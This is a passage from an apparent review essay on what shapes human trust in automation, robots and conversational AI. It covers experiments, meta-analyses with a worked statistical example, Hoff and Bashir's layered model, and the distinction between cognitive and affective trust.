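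A recent experiment compared purpose with performance directly. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, gave 400 US adults ten tokens each and let them send any number to another player. The experimenters tripled whatever a participant sent, and the other player could return any amount. They described this player as a human or an AI agent, with a skill rating of 1 or 10 out of 10, and as either a partner who wanted what was best for the participant or an opponent who wanted what was best for itself.

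Samson and Zaleskiewicz expected skill to matter more for the AI agent, but intent mattered far more. Across human and AI players, participants sent an average of 6.31 tokens to well-meaning players and 4.16 to selfish ones, compared with 5.56 to skilled players and 4.89 to unskilled ones. Selfish intent also reduced the average more for AI players, from 6.32 to 3.47 tokens, than for human ones, from 6.31 to 4.85.

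The game gave participants more reason to care about intent than skill. A participant gets tokens back only if the other player chooses to return them, and it is unclear how that player's skill would help her. A skilled opponent might be worse for her than a clumsy one. A well-meaning but incompetent system would be little use for formulas or medical advice. The stakes were also tiny, since all ten tokens were worth ten pence in total. The game's structure cannot easily explain why selfishness counted more against the AI, but that difference only just reached statistical significance.

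A statement about purpose can also change how people judge performance. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), people talked to the same chatbot after reading that its motives were caring or manipulative, or that it had none. Those who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. This looks like the inference from purpose to performance that Lee and See describe. But according to MIT News, descriptions of an AI also change how people behave towards it, and the AI responds to that behaviour, so some of the people who expected a caring chatbot may have had better conversations with it.

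The results for process are mixed. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested an AI assistant on 270 US Reddit users and found that adding a brief rationale had no reliable effect on any of six outcomes, including how intelligent the assistant seemed. One short rationale may give too little information about how a system works. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people using an automated target-recognition system trusted it more if they knew which kind of error it tended to make. Whether the system gave few or many false alarms had no significant effect on trust. The information raised trust, but higher trust is not necessarily more appropriate. Knowledge of a system's typical errors is also arguably information about either process or performance, which makes it hard to test the two separately.

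The predictions about stability and conflict seem to be the least tested on machines. Experiments that change how a machine is described and then measure trust once cannot show whether trust would survive a later failure. Lee and See took these ideas mainly from research on couples and managers, including a finding that trust suffers particularly when managers' actions contradict their stated intentions. They also based the model partly on the automation studies they reviewed, so those studies are not independent tests of it.

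Lee and See themselves also noted that in 2004 there was very little research on how culture and organisations affect trust in automation, and none on groups who share responsibility for it. In such a group, each person has to judge whether colleagues trust the automation appropriately, which Lee and See call *meta trust*. They also wanted more research on whether trusting people adjust their trust better than others. In one experiment, people who scored high on a measure of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers, the reverse of what one would expect.

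### From calibration to responsivity

Erin Chiou and John Lee later revised this approach in *Trusting Automation: Designing for Responsivity and Resilience*. They argued that calibration had become too narrow an aim as automation grew more capable and organisations less hierarchical. Research on calibration usually assumes that one person supervises a machine and decides how far to rely on it. Chiou and Lee wanted researchers to study cooperation as well, including how people influence automation and resolve conflicting goals with it. They were also interested in resilience, which depends on the whole system of people and machines rather than on one person's reliance on one machine.

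They therefore proposed that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which the machine also adjusts to the person. Their framework considers the situation people face, the signals they interpret, the sequence of their interactions and the strategies they adopt. If a chatbot responds differently to a suspicious user and a friendly one, its capability depends partly on how each of them treats it, so they can't calibrate their trust to a fixed level of capability.

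The machine's side of this process is *responsivity*. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica R. Lee (not the Lee of Lee and See) define it as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations within particular goal environments. They accept that people need information about a system's purpose, process and performance, but doubt that more information always helps. Too much can tire people, who may then leave the work to the machine and feel that it is responsible too. Even a fast, accurate answer can be a nuisance if it interrupts at the wrong moment.

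Critics object that the relational view is too abstract to guide design. Chiou and Jessica Lee are trying to meet this objection with a way of measuring responsivity. Their team listed 15 issues that can affect an operator's trust and grouped them into five criteria. A responsive machine should:

- have the resources for its task, and report promptly when it lacks them
- anticipate a person's needs, and notice when she has missed a signal
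- make clear who is doing what
- monitor and interpret its surroundings
- put shared goals first, even when they conflict with the person's own.

The team then searched for studies that might support or contradict these criteria, found 2,981 titles and selected 315 for full review. They reported substantial support for each criterion and no gaps so far. But the criteria are so broad that it is hard to imagine a study contradicting them. The team had not yet turned the criteria into a scale or tested that scale on people.

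Putting shared goals first also creates a problem for Lee and See's definition of trust, which is about whether an agent will help a person achieve her own goals. Suppose the analyst wants to check every reference in a report, but her firm wants the report tonight. A chatbot that prioritizes the firm's deadline could meet the shared-goals criterion, yet she would have good reason to trust it less.

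## What meta-analyses find about the causes of trust

Lee and See's model lists many factors that can affect trust but does not rank them by importance. A *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies, can help show which matter most. Since 2011, researchers have published meta-analyses on trust in robots, in automation generally and in AI. Their best-known conclusion is that a machine's performance has the largest effect. Performance clearly affects trust, but the evidence that it matters more than any other factor is much weaker.

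### How researchers combine studies

Studies measure trust on different scales, so a meta-analysis first converts each result into a common unit, the *effect size*. For an experiment, this is usually the *standardised difference*, the gap between two groups' average trust divided by the standard deviation. If average trust is 5.2 for a reliable robot and 4.6 for an unreliable one, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the standardised difference is 0.5. For a survey, the effect size is usually a correlation. By a common convention, a standardised difference of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, while a correlation of 0.25 is medium and 0.40 is large.

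The researchers then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to larger studies because chance distorts them less. Here are three invented experiments that compare a reliable robot with an unreliable one:

| Experiment | Participants | Standardised difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.9 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 0.6 | 25 |
| C | 200 | 0.2 | 50 |

Each weight is the number of participants divided by four, which is a good approximation when the two groups are the same size. The pooled effect is:

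(10 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.2) / 85 = 0.40

The three results also differ from each other by more than chance would usually produce. Researchers call this *heterogeneity*. To measure it, they multiply each weight by the squared distance between that study's result and the pooled effect, and add up the answers:

Q = 10 × 0.5² + 25 × 0.2² + 50 × 0.2² = 5.5

If the results of the three experiments differed only by chance, Q would average about 2, one less than the number of studies. I² is the share of Q above that level, which here is (5.5 − 2) / 5.5, or 64%. Perhaps the results varied more than chance would predict because the unreliable robot failed constantly in experiment A but only occasionally in experiment C.

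The method that gave the average of 0.40 assumes that all three experiments estimate the same true effect. A *random-effects* analysis allows the true effect to differ between studies, so it weights the studies more equally and includes more uncertainty. Here it gives an average of 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.89. The simpler method gives an interval from 0.19 to 0.61, which is too narrow if the true effect differs between the experiments.

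### The first results on robots

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes two very different ways soldiers have treated their robots. One bomb-disposal unit gave its robot promotions and Purple Hearts. The US military sent a robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe.

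To find out what produces such differences, the researchers collected 29 papers from 1996 to 2010. They took 69 correlations from 10 of the papers and 47 experimental effects from 11. They excluded decision aids, such as the detector in Dzindolet's soldier experiments, because they wanted to study only robots.

"A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction" sorts the possible causes of trust into human, environmental and robot causes. Human causes include a person's abilities and personality, and environmental causes include the team and the task. Robot causes are divided into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as how close the robot is, its personality and how human it seems.

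Causes related to the robot had an average correlation of 0.24 with trust, compared with 0.11 for environmental causes and 0.09 for human ones. Among the robot causes, performance had a correlation of 0.34 and attributes just 0.03. Performance also had a larger effect than attributes in the experiments, with standardised differences of 0.71 and 0.47. Hancock and colleagues concluded that performance had the strongest association with trust and that there was little evidence for human causes.

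The experimental result for human causes, −0.02, comes from only two studies. Their published effects were +0.01 and −0.88, which can average −0.02 only if the second study had about 3% of the weight, so one of these figures may be a misprint. The researchers warned against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant. They listed training, self-confidence and propensity to trust among the topics hardly anyone had studied with robots.

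### From robots to automation and AI

Five years later, some of the same researchers extended the analysis to automation of all kinds in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016). They used 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. The overall standardised difference was 0.48, down from 0.71 in the robot analysis, and the overall correlation was 0.34, up from 0.26.

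The biggest change was in the human causes. Their standardised difference was now 0.49, almost the same as the 0.53 for causes related to the automation. The correlations, which came from a different set of studies, were still much higher for the automation (0.41) than for the human causes (0.16). These are equivalent to standardised differences of about 0.90 and 0.32. There were still too few studies to calculate an effect for the environment.

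Hancock returned to robots in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), written with Kessler, Kaplan and others. The paper kept the three groups of causes but called the third "context". It identified individual causes within each group, as well as several that the 2011 analysis had lacked. It also concluded that the three groups were valid, but this is an easy test to pass, since almost anything that affects trust must belong to the person, the machine or the situation.

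*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Kaplan, Kessler, Brill and Hancock, uses the same three groups and is the first of this series to deal with AI. In *Trust in AI*, a talk to the US National Academies, Hancock (2021) explained that each study had to come from a peer-reviewed journal or conference proceedings and measure trust in AI as an outcome. The analysis excluded vulnerable groups, such as medical patients and people under 18. The results are therefore a weak guide to how patients come to trust medical AI, although a later review, *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, uses the same grouping for that purpose.

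In the talk, Hancock said that reliability remained critical to trust in AI but called the rigorous research "threadbare". The least studied subjects were context and human-AI teams. Evidence on context had also been scarce in 2016.

### AI assistants and language models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, combined 65 articles on AI assistants that people can talk or type to, with 106 effect sizes and 44,803 participants. They looked at seven possible causes of trust instead of three broad groups.

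Social influence, such as the opinions of friends, had the strongest correlation with trust (0.445), followed by social presence (0.440), performance (0.430) and usefulness (0.421). These four are too close for their order to mean much. Ease of use (0.315) and anthropomorphism (0.281) had weaker correlations with trust, and perceived risk had a negative one (−0.344).

The table below shows the main results. Half of it gives correlations and the other half gives standardised differences, which are on a different scale, so figures from the two halves are not directly comparable. Brackets show the number of papers, where the researchers gave it for each cause.

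| Cause of trust | Correlation: robots, Hancock and colleagues | Correlation: automation, Schaefer and colleagues | Correlation: AI assistants, Zhang and colleagues | Standardised difference: robots, Hancock and colleagues | Standardised difference: automation, Schaefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 0.26 (10) | 0.34 | – | 0.71 (11) | 0.48 |
| Machine, all | 0.24 (8) | 0.41 | – | 0.67 (8) | 0.53 |
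| Machine, performance | 0.34 (5) | – | 0.43 | 0.71 (2) | – |
| Machine, attributes | 0.03 (5) | – | 0.28 (anthropomorphism only) | 0.47 (8) | – |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | 0.16 | – | −0.02 (2) | 0.49 |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | too few studies | – | 0.47 (5) | too few studies |

The figures for AI assistants are reported to three decimal places but are less exact than that. When an article did not report a correlation, Zhang and colleagues estimated it from other statistics. If the article gave a positive path coefficient, they multiplied it by 0.98 and added 0.05. The resulting estimate can be far off. In Gefen and colleagues' study of online shops, the formula would convert the path coefficient of 0.26 from trust to intention into a correlation of 0.30, less than half the actual 0.62.

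Results also varied widely across studies, with an I² of 82% for anthropomorphism and 98% for usefulness. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this variation to differences in users' cultures and in what the assistants were for. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot adoption, likewise found that anthropomorphism influenced trust more in Eastern cultures and usefulness influenced it more in Western ones. If so, a worldwide average depends partly on where researchers recruited people, and it could mislead designers in both Eastern and Western countries.

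None of these analyses isolates the causes of trust in language models. Zhang and colleagues searched for "generative AI", chatbots and voice assistants in articles from 2015 to July 2024, so their averages mix very different products and leave out later research. *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) pooled research on ChatGPT alone, but it examined why people accept the system, not why they trust it. The ChatGPT survey by Choudhury and Shamszare showed that trust is only one possible reason for acceptance.

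### Whether performance matters most

The claim that performance dominates comes mainly from the 2011 robot analysis, which had very few studies to support it. All eight papers that reported experiments on robot-related causes of trust varied the robot's attributes, but only two varied its performance. Those two found similar effects, 0.71 and 0.74, with 554 participants in total. Even so, if each had split its participants evenly between two conditions, the confidence interval for performance would run from roughly 0.54 to 0.88, overlapping the published interval for attributes of 0.28 to 0.65.

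The correlations seem to separate performance from attributes more clearly, but the five papers on performance disagreed widely. According to the published figures, chance explains only about 3% of the variation between them. The published confidence interval, from 0.25 to 0.43, does not reflect this disagreement. Dividing the variance between the papers (0.43) by five and taking the square root gives a rough random-effects standard error of 0.29. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the 0.34 estimate runs from −0.2 to 0.9, so performance could be far more important than the other causes or no more important.

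More studies would narrow these intervals but would not fix a deeper problem with ranking causes by effect size, which is that the size of an effect depends on how much the experimenter changed the cause. Suppose that every ten-point rise in a robot's reliability adds 0.3 points of trust on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.2. An experimenter who compares 60% reliability with 90% will find a standardised difference of 0.75. One who compares 85% with 90% will find 0.13, even though each point of reliability adds the same amount of trust in both experiments.

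Humanlike design and reliability have no common unit, so there is no way to tell whether giving a robot a face is a bigger or smaller change than raising its reliability by five points. A pooled ranking of causes therefore partly reflects how much researchers varied each one. The order can also change easily. In Samson and Zaleskiewicz's token game, where skill was of little use, intent mattered more than skill.

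Correlations have a similar weakness because they depend on how much people or machines differ within a study. If all the participants are engineering students, their training and attitudes may vary too little to show any link with trust. This could help explain the low correlations for human causes. Colquitt and colleagues pooled far more samples from workplaces and did find a link between propensity to trust and trust.

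The way researchers measure trust may also make performance look more important than it is. Hancock and colleagues found that studies of robots relied almost entirely on people's own ratings. Many trust questionnaires, including the Jian scale, have items on whether a system is reliable. Someone who has just watched a robot fail will probably rate it as unreliable, even if her willingness to depend on it has hardly changed. A scale with more questions about honesty or care would probably make performance look less important.

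In surveys of AI assistants, "performance" often means the user's own opinion of how well the assistant works, so common method variance can strengthen its measured link with trust. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 0.43 is therefore better evidence of how people's opinions go together than of how trust would change if a company made its assistant more accurate. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* concludes that people's judgments of trustworthiness often rise with a system's actual trustworthiness, but that accuracy alone does not determine them.

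*Publication bias* could inflate all of these effects. Journals are more likely to accept a study that finds an effect than one that finds none, so a meta-analysis of published work tends to overestimate effects. Hancock and colleagues reduced this risk by searching dissertations and army technical reports. Kaplan and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed articles and conference papers, so their analysis is more exposed to this bias.

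Zhang and colleagues reported finding no publication bias, but their checks were weak. They first drew a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its precision. The plot is lopsided if small studies appear only when they find large effects. Theirs was symmetrical, but nearly all the studies were clustered at the precise end, leaving few small ones to compare. They then calculated how many unpublished studies with no effect would make each result statistically insignificant. For anthropomorphism, the number was about 309, so the link is unlikely to be entirely a result of publication bias, but this does not show whether the true correlation is 0.28 or 0.15.

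Publication bias would change the ranking only if it were stronger for some causes than for others, which is possible. A researcher who finds that people trust a failing robot as much as a working one may suspect that the experiment went wrong and never submit the result. A null result for the robot's voice would seem less strange, so the researcher might be more willing to submit it.

On balance, performance affects trust. Two consistent experiments in the 2011 analysis support this, as do many individual studies since Muir and Moray's milk plant study. But performance has not been shown to be the strongest cause. The best test would vary performance and several other causes in the same experiment, over the range that users of a real product would encounter.

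### Which models the results support

Muir's competence-focused model, Lee and See's model, and the ability, benevolence and integrity model all predict that people will trust a machine more if it works better. Evidence that performance affects trust therefore supports all three equally.

Evidence about process is more useful because fewer models give process a separate role. Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable AI is and how much people trust it. They were re-examining the common belief that explanations automatically produce trust, and concluded that explainability was only one of several influences. The result fits Lee and See's claim that people use information about how a system works, but it would also fit if explanations made a system look competent whether or not anyone learned from them. Most of the evidence came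 from non-generative AI.

The 2011 analysis divides robot-related causes of trust only into performance and attributes, with no separate category for purpose, benevolence or integrity. A study of whether a robot's designers meant well would have to go under performance or attributes, where its result would be averaged with the others. The pooled results for robots therefore cannot show whether people judge a machine's intentions separately from its skill. NASA's *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* does separate performance, process and purpose, but it relates them to where people look, not to what made them trust the automation.

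Pooling surveys does not settle whether, in technology acceptance models, perceived usefulness should be treated as a cause of trust or a result of it. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a cause, Gefen and colleagues assumed it was a result, and a correlation of 0.42 fits both equally well. The direction of the link between social presence and trust is also unclear. People may trust an assistant because using it feels like being with someone, as researchers who see computers as social actors would expect, or they may feel at ease with it because they already trust it.

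The meta-analyses barely test the models that describe how trust changes. Hancock and colleagues note that nearly all the robot studies measured trust once, after a single interaction. One rating is not enough to test Lee and Moray's equation, Gao and Lee's cycle or Muir's prediction about the order in which trust develops.

The studies also provide little evidence about situations in which people have something to lose. McKenna and colleagues, who carried out a separate meta-analysis of trust in robots, describe the vulnerability of the person who trusts as an often overlooked factor. A cause of trust may matter more or less when a mistake could injure someone than it does in a harmless laboratory task.

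These analyses also don't measure calibration, because every effect size in them increases with trust, whether or not the machine is trustworthy. Hancock warned in his talk that the model of trust in AI could help people increase trust even in malevolent systems.

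## Hoff and Bashir's three layers of trust

The meta-analyses of robots and automation sort the causes of trust by whether they come from the person, the machine or the setting. *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) instead divides them partly by how long they last. Some influences stay with a person for years, some depend on the situation, and some come from what the person knows about a particular system.

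Hoff and Bashir based their model on a systematic review of experiments from January 2002 to June 2013. The review begins roughly where Lee and See's evidence ends. A paper qualified only if people in the experiment worked with an automated system to achieve a goal, and the researchers measured how trust, or behaviour related to trust, varied with another variable. Hoff and Bashir found 101 qualifying papers, which reported 127 studies.

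The rules exclude the kind of surveys that technology acceptance researchers use. They also leave the review with little information about people who never try a system. Because the search ended in 2013, none of the evidence comes from chatbots built on large language models.

### What each layer contains

*Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or situation. It resembles propensity to trust in Mayer and colleagues' model, except that it concerns machines. Hoff and Bashir relate it to culture, age, gender and personality. It is stable, but *Remotely seeing is believing* points out that long-term experience can change it.

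*Situational trust* depends on the circumstances in which someone uses a system. External circumstances include the difficulty of the task, the workload, the risks and the user's organisation. Internal ones include the user's mood, self-confidence and expertise in the subject. *Trust in automated vehicles* gives examples from driving, including overtaking, the weather and the light. A driver might let her car steer on an empty road but take over to pass a lorry at night, even though her opinion of the car hasn't changed.

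*Learned trust* comes from what a person knows about the particular system, and Hoff and Bashir divide it into two kinds. *Initial learned trust* is her trust before she uses the system, based on its reputation, what others have told her and her experience with similar products. *Dynamic learned trust* changes as she uses the system, mainly in response to how well it performs.

Hoff and Bashir place design features such as appearance, ease of use and communication style under dynamic learned trust because design affects how people perceive a system's performance. For example, two navigation apps might choose equally good routes, but a driver may think better of the one that explains a detour.

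*Trust in automated vehicles* credits Marsh and Dibben with proposing the three layers before Hoff and Bashir did. A later paper, *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, instead uses a framework with four stages (dispositional, initial, ongoing and post-task trust) and no separate situational layer.

### One person on two days

Suppose a journalist starts using an AI tool to transcribe recordings. She uses it on Monday for an interview with a baker and on Thursday for a court hearing.

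| | Monday: the baker | Thursday: the court hearing |
|---|---|---|
| **Dispositional** | She usually gives new technology the benefit of the doubt | No change |
| **Situational** | She has all afternoon, knows the subject, and a mistake would be a small embarrassment | Her story is due in an hour, she does not know the legal terms, and a misquotation could lead to a lawsuit |
| **Initial learned** | A colleague recommended the tool | She also remembers how it did on Monday |
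| **Dynamic learned** | It gets two names wrong and everything else right | It gets every passage she checks right |

She might rate her trust in the tool at 8 out of 10 before she uses it on Monday, 7 when she has finished, and 5 before she starts on Thursday. The first drop is a change in learned trust, because she has found two wrong names. She has learned nothing more about the tool by Thursday, so the second drop comes from the situation. A researcher who had only the first and last ratings might attribute the whole three-point drop to those errors.

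The ratings do not determine how much she relies on the tool. On Monday she has time to compare the whole transcript with the recording. On Thursday she trusts the tool less but relies on it more, because with an hour left she can check only a few passages.

### When trust governs reliance

Hoff and Bashir also identified conditions that affect how closely reliance follows trust, including how complex the automation or task is, how free people are to choose, and whether they can compare the automation's work with their own.

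Freedom of choice is the simplest of these. The journalist's deadline took away most of hers, much as a heavy workload does for operators. Patton distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that a person can switch on and off. How much people depend on always-present automation varies with their trust, its accuracy, the difficulty of the task and their experience. When people can switch the automation on and off, a small body of research suggests that trust and self-confidence together affect the decision to use it, but accuracy and difficulty do not.

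People depend more on trust when a system is complex because its work is harder to check. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that answer questions about cybersecurity policy, cites interviews that led to this conclusion about AI.

A task can be complex for one person and simple for another, so expertise should matter too. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, novices who trusted the automation more also complied with it more, but this was not true of experts. This may be because experts can judge for themselves from the image of a bag whether the alarm is right.

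Being able to compare the automation with manual work has a less obvious effect. If the journalist types out five minutes of the recording herself, she can compare the tool with her own typing, as operators do in Lee and Moray's model. Without any comparison, she may keep using the tool out of habit, however much or little she trusts it. But if she knew exactly how the two compared, she would hardly need trust. People may also use a machine they distrust if doing the work by hand would be worse. *Understanding Is Key* describes experiments with the pasteurisation plant in which operators used unreliable automation during faults because they could not manage the plant by hand.

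These conditions could help explain the low average correlation between trust and reliance, but researchers would need to sort the studies by condition to find out how much.

### Whether disposition matters less with experience

If the layers are separate, a person's general tendency to trust machines should differ from her trust in a machine she has used. Merritt and Ilgen tested this in 2008 by having students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. They asked the students about trust before and after they used the aid. The earlier answers reflected dispositional trust, the later ones reflected trust based on the students' history with the aid, and the two kinds of trust related differently to other variables. A researcher who asks people whether they trust a machine they have never used may therefore learn more about the people than about the machine.

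Dispositional trust should also matter most at the start, as Mayer and colleagues expected of propensity to trust. *Trusting Robocop* summarises research in which dispositional trust and extraversion were related to trust in automation, particularly early on, before people had a basis for judging the system.

Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, tested this with a humanoid household robot in Germany. The experiment ran in four steps:

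1. Participants saw a short demonstration of what the robot could do.
2. They completed questionnaires about their propensity to trust automated technology, their attitudes to robots, how anxious they felt, and their initial trust in this robot.
3. The robot drove towards them from 3.7 metres away, and they said "stop" when they began to feel uncomfortable. They then rated their trust again.
4. The robot approached a second time, and they gave a final rating.

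An operator controlled the robot remotely, and the robot made no errors. The analysis covered 28 people. Their average trust rose from 5.10 out of 7 before the first approach to 5.34 after it and 5.54 after the second.

| | Correlation with initial trust | After the first approach | After the second approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety at the start | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.31 |
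| Negative attitudes to robots | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.57 |

Propensity seems to have mattered less by the end, as the layered model would suggest. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval around the last correlation of 0.20 runs from about −0.19 to 0.53, so the influence of propensity may not have faded at all.

Anxiety statistically accounted for the link between propensity and initial trust. People who were less inclined to trust automation felt more anxious about meeting the robot, and more anxious people trusted it less. This suggests that a lasting trait might affect trust through a passing state, but participants reported their propensity, anxiety and trust at about the same time, so the order is an assumption.

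Negative attitudes to robots are hard to place in the model. Like a disposition, they concern robots in general, but people partly learn them, and their correlation with trust did not weaken with experience. Two uneventful approaches may have been too little experience to change anyone's mind. Initial trust had a correlation of 0.79 with trust after the first approach and 0.72 after the second, so most people kept roughly the same level of trust relative to others.

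The experiment also measured how close people let the robot come. On average they stopped it 35 centimetres away the first time and 19 centimetres the second. Trust did not reliably predict this distance on either occasion.

The longer memory-test experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* suggests that disposition continues to matter, because participants' propensity to trust still predicted their trust after all 40 tests. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, propensity explained about 9% of the variation in Jian scale scores that the aid's reliability did not explain, and about 12% on Muir and Moray's questions. These percentages correspond to correlations of 0.31 and 0.35, which are well inside the interval for Miller and colleagues' last result, so the two studies are consistent.

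Part of this lasting link may reflect common method variance, because propensity and trust were both self-rated. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that experience soon erases the effect of disposition on trust. It is also a reason for caution about the low pooled correlations between human factors and trust in early robot research.

Disposition may affect how trust changes as well as where it starts. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) examined three patterns of change among 130 people. "Bayesian decision makers" adjust their trust steadily as evidence comes in, the trust of "oscillators" swings dramatically, and "disbelievers" trust very little throughout. Personal characteristics differed between the three groups. If this holds up, the dispositional and learned layers are not independent, because people with different dispositions could learn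 different things from the same error.

### Learned trust in a chatbot

In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) tracked learned trust over seven rounds of an investment task. In each round, 132 students in Shanghai received 100 virtual coins. A chatbot called Tobi recommended digital artworks, and the students decided how many coins to invest on its advice. After seeing the result, they rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10. The researchers made the investments lose money in the fourth and sixth rounds.

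The average trust rating rose from 7.40 to 8.23 over the first three rounds. The table shows the averages for the remaining rounds.

| Round | Coins invested | Result | Trust rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.3 | Loss | 6.18 |
| 5 | 71.0 | Gain | 7.34 |
| 6 | 73.9 | Loss | 5.53 |
| 7 | 79.3 | Gain | 7.06 |

The ratings fell after each loss and partly recovered after each gain, as dynamic learned trust should. The investments followed the ratings only loosely. The first loss lowered the average rating by about two points on an eleven-point scale but reduced the next investment by only five coins out of 100. Trust was lowest after the second loss, yet students then made their largest investments of the game. Mou and colleagues think students decided to go all in because it was the last round, which would mean the situation changed what they did without any sign that they trusted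 Tobi more.

The experiment also tested a design feature. Tobi spoke to half the students as a friend and to the others as a servant who called them "master". In the first round, students invested an average of 76.0 coins with the friend and 65.7 with the servant. They had not yet seen any results, so Tobi's manner must have affected them in some way other than by changing how they saw its performance. This does not fit well with a model that treats design mainly as an influence on perceived performance. Trust ratings after the first round were about the same for both versions.

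After the first loss, the average rating fell by 1.53 points for the friend and 2.58 for the servant. Mou and colleagues conclude that friendliness reduces the damage to trust and helps repair it. The ratings support the first claim, but the two versions did not differ reliably in how far investments fell. They also did not differ reliably in how far investments or ratings recovered.

Students may have invested more freely than they would have with their own money, especially because the researchers offered the five best players a chance of a bonus. Tobi was actually a research assistant typing from a script, which kept its behaviour consistent but removed the unpredictable errors that real chatbots make.

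Mou and colleagues kept the task the same throughout, so their experiment offers little evidence about how trust in AI changes between tasks. *Assistant or Actor?*, which cites the three layers, had students use a general-purpose AI agent for several tasks, including comparing three internship offers to recommend the best match and planning two days around assignments, a work shift and exam revision. Varying the task makes it possible to see whether a student trusts the same agent differently from one task to the next.

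### A list without quantities

The most serious objection to the model is that it lists many influences on trust but does not give their sizes or a rule for combining them, so it could not have predicted that the journalist's trust would fall to 5 on Thursday. If the deadline alone would have lowered her trust by one point, and the risk of a lawsuit alone would have done the same, the model does not specify whether the two together should lower it by two points, or by more because she has no time to catch a dangerous mistake.

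Without such rules, the model is also hard to prove wrong, because nearly any new finding will fit one of its layers. The same is true of the three groups of causes in the meta-analyses. Some findings fit more than one layer. The model classes expertise and self-confidence as situational, although expertise takes years to acquire and some people are confident about most things.

Other researchers have built quantitative models. Lee and Moray's equation gives a number for trust after a fault, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed many later mathematical models. *Toward a Unified Theory of Learned Trust in Interpersonal and Human-Machine Interactions* (2019) describes a computer simulation that combines several ways of learning. The simulation accounts for findings such as the greater impact of early breaches of trust, and it makes testable predictions.

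These models are more exact partly because they cover less. Lee and Moray's equation needs an initial rating and does not explain why one operator begins at 8 and another at 4. Dispositional and initial learned trust attempt to explain that difference. The equation's fixed weights would also be wrong for some people if disbelievers and oscillators respond to errors differently.

A list can also show researchers what they have left out. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, noticed that most experiments covered specialised fields, such as flight management and the military, and specific groups of users. They used the layered model to design a study of consumer technology with young adults, military personnel and older adults. They also noted that the model contained only hints about how a technology's field of use affects trust.

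The objection is therefore right about prediction, and calling the layers a model may overstate their predictive power. But separating them helps researchers design experiments. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot's errors reduce trust should measure people's propensity to trust before they use it, keep the task and workload the same, and ask about trust before and after the errors. To test whether the situation changes an error's effect, she could give half the participants a tight deadline and show half of each group a mistake. If the mistake lowered trust by one point without a deadline and by three points with one, she would have part of the model's missing rule for combining the layers.

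## Cognitive and affective trust in conversational AI

Hoff and Bashir's model sorts influences on trust partly by how long they last. Trust can also be divided by whether it rests on judgment or on feeling. A man who has lost his job and talks to a chatbot most evenings may trust it to explain the tax on his redundancy pay because its earlier answers were correct, which is *cognitive trust*. He may also feel that it cares how he is coping, which is *affective trust*. Few people would feel this about an autopilot, so the distinction matters more for conversational AI than for most older automation.

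### Trust between colleagues

The best-known version of the distinction comes from *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995), a study of managers and professionals. McAllister wrote eleven statements about colleagues, which participants rated from 1 to 7. Six are about cognitive trust, for example that a colleague approaches the job with professionalism and has a track record that gives no reason to doubt their competence. Five are about affective trust, for example that two colleagues can share their feelings and hopes, and that both would feel a loss if one of them moved away.

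The first participants each nominated one colleague they worked well with and one they worked less well with. In all, 194 people took part, which gave 175 complete pairs. Average cognitive trust was 5.43 and average affective trust was 4.71.

McAllister expected affective trust to need some cognitive trust first. Until a colleague has proved reliable, people may see a favour as an attempt to impress them rather than as a sign of care. As expected, people whose cognitive trust in a colleague was one standard deviation higher had affective trust about 0.63 standard deviations higher, with the colleague's helpfulness and the amount of contact held constant. But the survey could not test whether affective trust also raised cognitive trust. McAllister thought this could happen in mature relationships, where people who are sure that a colleague cares about them may explain away that colleague's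 failures.

Cognitive trust also correlated more strongly than affective trust with ratings of the colleague's performance by a third person, usually a superior (0.40 versus 0.18). By a rough calculation from the published correlations, affective trust had no positive link with these ratings when cognitive trust was held constant, so feeling close to a colleague seems to have given no further indication of how well the colleague did the job.

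### From colleagues to software

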